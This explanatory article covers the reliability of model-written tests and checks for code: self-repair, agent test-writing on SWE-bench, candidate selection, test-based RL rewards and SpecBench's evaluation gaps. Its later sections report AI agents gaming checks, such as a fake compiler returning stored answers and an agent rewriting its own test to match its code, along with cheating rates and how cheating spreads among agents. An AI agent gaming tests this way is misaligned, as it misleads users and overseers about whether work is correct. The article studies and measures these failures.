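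About 90% of the expected outputs in GPT-4o's tests were right. But one wrong output in ten is enough to send a correct program back for repair, and the tests for 41% of the problems contained at least one. GPT-4o's program was correct but failed its own tests on 33.5% of the problems. It was wrong and failed them on only 9.8%, so about three quarters of the failures were false alarms. Even if GPT-4o had fixed half of the wrong programs that failed, breaking one in seven of the correct programs that failed would have cancelled the gain.

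When a program fails the model's own tests, the program is more likely to be wrong if the problems are harder, because more of the programs are wrong to begin with. GPT-4o solved only 46.0% of 450 LiveCodeBench contest problems at first, and 62% of the programs that failed its own tests were wrong. Two rounds of repair raised its score to 48.0%. The other three models' scores still fell, so this kind of repair is risky even on harder problems.

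Hiding the expected outputs helped. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was told only that its program had failed, its score on HumanEval fell to 86.6% instead of 79.3%. Chen, Tao and colleagues also tried showing the models the values of the variables at each step of a run, but not whether the test had passed. After two rounds, all four models improved slightly on LiveCodeBench, by 0.5 to 1.6 points. Both results fit the idea that wrong expected outputs caused much of the harm.

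### Do agents that write tests fix more bugs?

A modern agent working on a real project can read the project's code and run its existing tests, and it may recognise that a test it wrote itself is wrong. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,000 runs by six models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. All the models used a simple harness whose standard instructions recommend testing edge cases but let the model decide how.

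| Model | Tasks where it wrote a new test file | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file and did nearly as well as the best model. This shows that a strong model can do well without writing tests, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 would have done better with them, or whether MiniMax M2 would have done worse without them.

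The researchers changed the instructions for four of the models to see how writing tests affected their results. GPT-5.2, told to write at least one test file, started doing so on 93.2% of the tasks. It resolved 359 tasks, the same number as before, although 27 of them were different. Gemini 3 Pro, given a similar instruction, resolved five fewer. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, told not to write test files, resolved 13 and nine fewer, respectively, but they read 49.0% and 32.9% less text per task, which made them much cheaper to run.

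None of these differences was statistically significant. That doesn't prove the tests were useless, and Chen, Peng and colleagues don't claim it does. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. The researchers ran each model only once per set of instructions, so some of the 54 changed results for GPT-5.2 may be due to chance. The agents could run the project's own tests in either case, so the experiment compares working with and without extra test files on tasks where the maintainers had already written many tests.

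The contents of the files may explain why they did so little harm. On the tasks it resolved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 commands per task that print a value from the running program, and only five that compare a value with an expected one. The agent doesn't have to decide in advance what a printed value should be. It still has to judge the output, but it can do so after seeing what the program did, as the models did when they read the values of the variables step by step.

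### Choosing among several programs

A system can also generate many programs and submit one that passes a check. Suppose the check passes 90% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones, which would be good by the standards of most of the checks so far. If p is the share of correct programs among the candidates, the share among those that pass is

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)).

On an easier task one candidate in five might be correct, and on a harder one only one in fifty.

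| Correct candidates | Number generated | Correct ones that pass, on average | Wrong ones that pass, on average | Correct share of the passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 50 | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| 1 in 5 | 500 | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| 1 in 50 | 50 | 0.9 | 4.9 | 16% |
| 1 in 50 | 500 | 9 | 49 | 16% |

The check is the same for the harder task as for the easier one, but a passing program is now about five times as likely to be wrong as right. Generating more candidates doesn't improve those odds, because it adds correct and wrong passes in the same proportion. When one candidate in fifty is correct, 50 attempts include a correct program 64% of the time, and 500 almost always do. But a system that picks at random from the programs that pass will still pick a wrong one 84% of the time.

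A pass multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 0.9/0.1, or 9. On the easier task this turns odds of 1 to 4 into 9 to 4, or 69%, and on the harder one it turns 1 to 49 into 9 to 49. To reach 69% on the harder task, the check would have to pass only about 0.8% of wrong programs instead of 10%. So the check has to be much better at rejecting wrong programs on the tasks the model is worst at.

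Tests for contest problems show this pattern. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) had three models write ten programs for each of 1,253 problems and compared the results of several sets of tests with the contest sites' official results. One set came from TACO, an older collection for which a language model wrote the test inputs directly. The table shows what percentage of the programs that passed TACO's tests were correct, by problem difficulty.

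| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 96.4 | 76.0 | 53.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 92.8 | 86.8 | 67.0 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 97.0 | 90.9 | 63.3 |

On the hardest problems, a program that passed the tests was probably right if GPT-4o wrote it, but probably wrong if the smallest model wrote it and it passed the same tests. Current models would solve far more of these problems, so their passing programs would be more likely to be right. But people also give them harder tasks, and a team usually tries 50 programs for one task because most of them fail.

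The formula doesn't explain the whole table, because the models also made different kinds of mistakes. About 30% of the models' wrong programs failed because they were too slow, compared with 15% of people's. Random inputs often miss this fault. He et al. give the example of adding up the distances from every point in a tree to its root. A simple program that walks each path separately is fast on a random tree, where most paths are short. If the tree is a single chain of 100,000 points, the same program needs about 5 billion steps, so whoever writes the tests has to think of including a chain.

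### Counting agreement as well as passes

CodeT (Chen et al., 2023) uses more information than a single PASS. It generates many programs and tests, then picks a program based on the agreement between them. It groups programs that pass exactly the same tests and scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass. It then takes a program from the group with the highest score.

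Suppose a model writes ten programs to split a bill, and eight tests, some of which are wrong. Four programs handle the odd cent properly and pass the same six tests, for a score of 4 × 6 = 24. Five programs lose the cent and pass three tests, for a score of 5 × 3 = 15. The last program has an unusual bug that matches two of the wrong tests, and it passes seven, for a score of 1 × 7 = 7. A system that picked the program with the most passes would choose the last program, while CodeT chooses one of the four that handle the cent properly.

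More candidates can help here, because wrong programs that fail in different ways end up in small groups. But CodeT doesn't protect against mistakes that many programs share. If seven of the ten programs give the odd cent to the wrong person, and the tests expect that too, their group wins easily.

Even when mistakes are scattered, selection can improve results only slightly. In the CodeSpecBench experiment, ranking Qwen3-32B's programs by specifications the model wrote itself raised the share of correct choices by less than three percentage points. Most of the programs were already correct, which left little room for improvement, but picking a correct one would have been more difficult on a harder set of problems.

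### Rewarding programs that pass

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks and making the attempts that earn a high reward more likely in future. For code, the reward is often 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. In a common method called group relative policy optimization, the model writes several programs for the same problem, and each program counts for its reward minus the group's average. A positive number makes similar programs more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. (The method usually also divides by the spread of the rewards, which doesn't change the signs.)

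Suppose a model in training writes eight bill splitters. For 1,000 cents and three people, two return `[334, 333, 333]`, one returns `[333, 334, 333]`, one returns `[1000, 0, 0]` and four return `[333, 333, 333]`. If any fair split is acceptable, here is how four checks would push the model:

| Check | `[334, 333, 333]` | `[333, 334, 333]` | `[1000, 0, 0]` | `[333, 333, 333]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
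| Accepts any fair split | +0.625 | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Accepts only `[334, 333, 333]` | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Accepts any shares that add up | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Always fails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the overly strict check, the model learns to avoid a correct solution as strongly as one that loses money. It may still write correct bill splitters, but only in the form the check's author had in mind. With the check on the sum, the model learns that charging everything to one person is as good as splitting the bill. This is worse because a program that charges one person is wrong and easier to write, so it may well become the usual answer over many rounds.

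In training, a check that always fails does the least harm. Every program gets the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that problem and the company wastes some computing time. The same would be true of the many model-written verifiers that rejected every hidden solution in VerifierBench. In repair, those verifiers would do far more harm, because an agent that trusted them would keep changing a program that was already right.

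He et al. built a collection called HardTests to measure how much the quality of tests matters. Language models write programs that generate difficult inputs, and human-written solutions supply the expected outputs. They keep the tests for a problem only if two of these solutions agree on nearly all the inputs. About a quarter of the problems can have more than one correct output, so for these a model also writes a function that recognises equivalent answers.

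They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with their own. They tested both versions on 105 new problems, measuring how often a single attempt was correct and how often at least one of ten attempts was correct.

| Training | One attempt correct | At least one of ten correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| With TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
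| With HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

Training with the weaker tests made single attempts slightly worse than no training. The difference between 37.0% and 39.4% is small for 105 problems and one training run with each set of tests. The difference for ten attempts is more convincing, at 68 problems (64.8%) compared with 60 (57.1%). *Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also reports better results after training with carefully checked tests, mostly on medium and hard problems, and more stable training.

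In another experiment, He and colleagues trained the model to imitate its own earlier programs. Single attempts were correct 36.0% of the time when all the examples had passed the tests and 34.0% when all had failed, both below the model's 38.5% without this training. A random mixture did worst, at 32.8%, which is hard to explain if the quality of the examples matters most. With ten attempts, the scores did rise with the quality of the examples, from 54.9% for the failing ones to 57.1% for the mixture and 60.0% for the passing ones. These results suggest that better tests help, but not in every kind of training or by every measure.

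The better tests also depended on existing human solutions. He and colleagues left out about a third of the problems they had collected because they had no human solution for them, and they list creating tests without such solutions as future work. Contest problems come with thousands of solutions, but a company that wants to train a model on payroll programs or refund rules may have only one, or none.

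### When the check becomes the target

The selection formula assumes that wrong programs pass the tests at a fixed rate. But an agent that revises its code until it passes gradually removes the faults the tests can detect and leaves the others. Almost every program passes in the end, so the tests no longer separate right programs from wrong ones.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 30 large programming tasks, from a data-format parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent saw a full specification and tests that each tried one feature. Hidden tests then tried the same features in combinations that the specification already required. The visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate corresponds to Sion and April's evaluation gap.

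Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, and the gaps tended to be wider on larger programs. The abstract of *SpecBench* says the gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The body of the paper puts the increase at about 27 points and applies it to the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rather than to the average. Code size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation, so it poorly predicts the gap for any one program. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none had a gap of zero.

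In one task, the agents had to build a database that answers queries in SQL, a language for asking questions about tables of data. One program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. It could combine two tables, and it could group rows and count them, which was enough to pass the visible tests. But it couldn't combine a table of employees with a table of departments and then count the employees in each department, because the code that grouped rows didn't recognise columns from the combined table.

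In a run on the C compiler task, the agent worked inside a search program that kept the version with the highest score on the visible tests. An early version was a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version compiled nothing and returned stored answers to the visible tests. The search program chose it over the real compiler because it passed 97% of the visible tests, even though it passed none of the hidden ones.

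Showing the agent more tests had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task shrank from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work when the visible tests required it. But on the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points. Longer searches didn't reliably close the gaps either.

### Gaming a check and being wrong about the task

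Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the "reward hacking gap". Reward hacking usually means earning a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. The fake compiler is a clear case, but the database isn't, because the agent tried to meet the specification and couldn't tell from the visible tests that anything was missing. They found that deliberate exploits were rare and failures like the database's far more common. The gap is therefore a poor measure of cheating, though it is a good measure of how much the visible tests overrate a program.

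The February function is also an honest mistake, because the agent believed its test and the test was wrong. Some cases are harder to classify. When Kimi K3 replaced the correct stress in its own test with a calculation that matched its program, it may have been trying to make the test pass, or it may have concluded that the first value was a mistake.

The two cases need different remedies. A clearer request or a test of the missing combination will help an agent that is trying to do the task, but an agent that is trying to get a pass may find a way around the new test too. Keeping that agent away from the tests and their expected answers helps more. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), simple protections of this general kind cut the rate of exploits by 87.7%, from about 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, without reducing the number of tasks completed. Some models that almost never cheated on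 the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, so a low rate on easy tasks may not hold on harder ones.

Models now differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), from the Chinese news site 东方财富网 (East Money), gives figures for some of the other 17 models tested, including 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

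The differences at the top of this list are less certain than they look. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, whose measured rate was also 4.1%. Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers more than fooling a check. In one scenario, an agent that had to free disk space deleted a file another team was using. But uncertainty of a few percentage points can't explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%. With the best of these models, an honest mistake in the tests is probably a bigger risk to the user than a deliberate attempt to get around them.

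How often agents cheat also depends on what they have seen other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments in which 20,111 agents built on six leading models were told that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted. In the first round, before they had seen any work by others, 33% cheated. The figure was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, and 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. A check that catches one agent's shortcut may therefore not stop the next agent from trying it, if both can read the same record of earlier work.

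Training can make the habit worse. Zhao and colleagues cite Thaman's finding that further reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. According to 东方财富网, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Accepting a faulty bill splitter during training can therefore do more harm than teaching the model to write that one program badly, because the model may also learn that passing the check is what counts.

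A failed hidden test shows that a program is wrong, but not whether the agent was gaming the visible tests. Reading the agent's work can sometimes settle that. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that in 72% of the cheating runs, the model explicitly justified what it was doing in its written reasoning. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model judge was very good at recognising clear cases of cheating, and that hidden tests added little. Such a judge would probably notice a compiler that contains only stored answers. It would have no reason to suspect the February function, which looks like ordinary code and passes all three of its tests.
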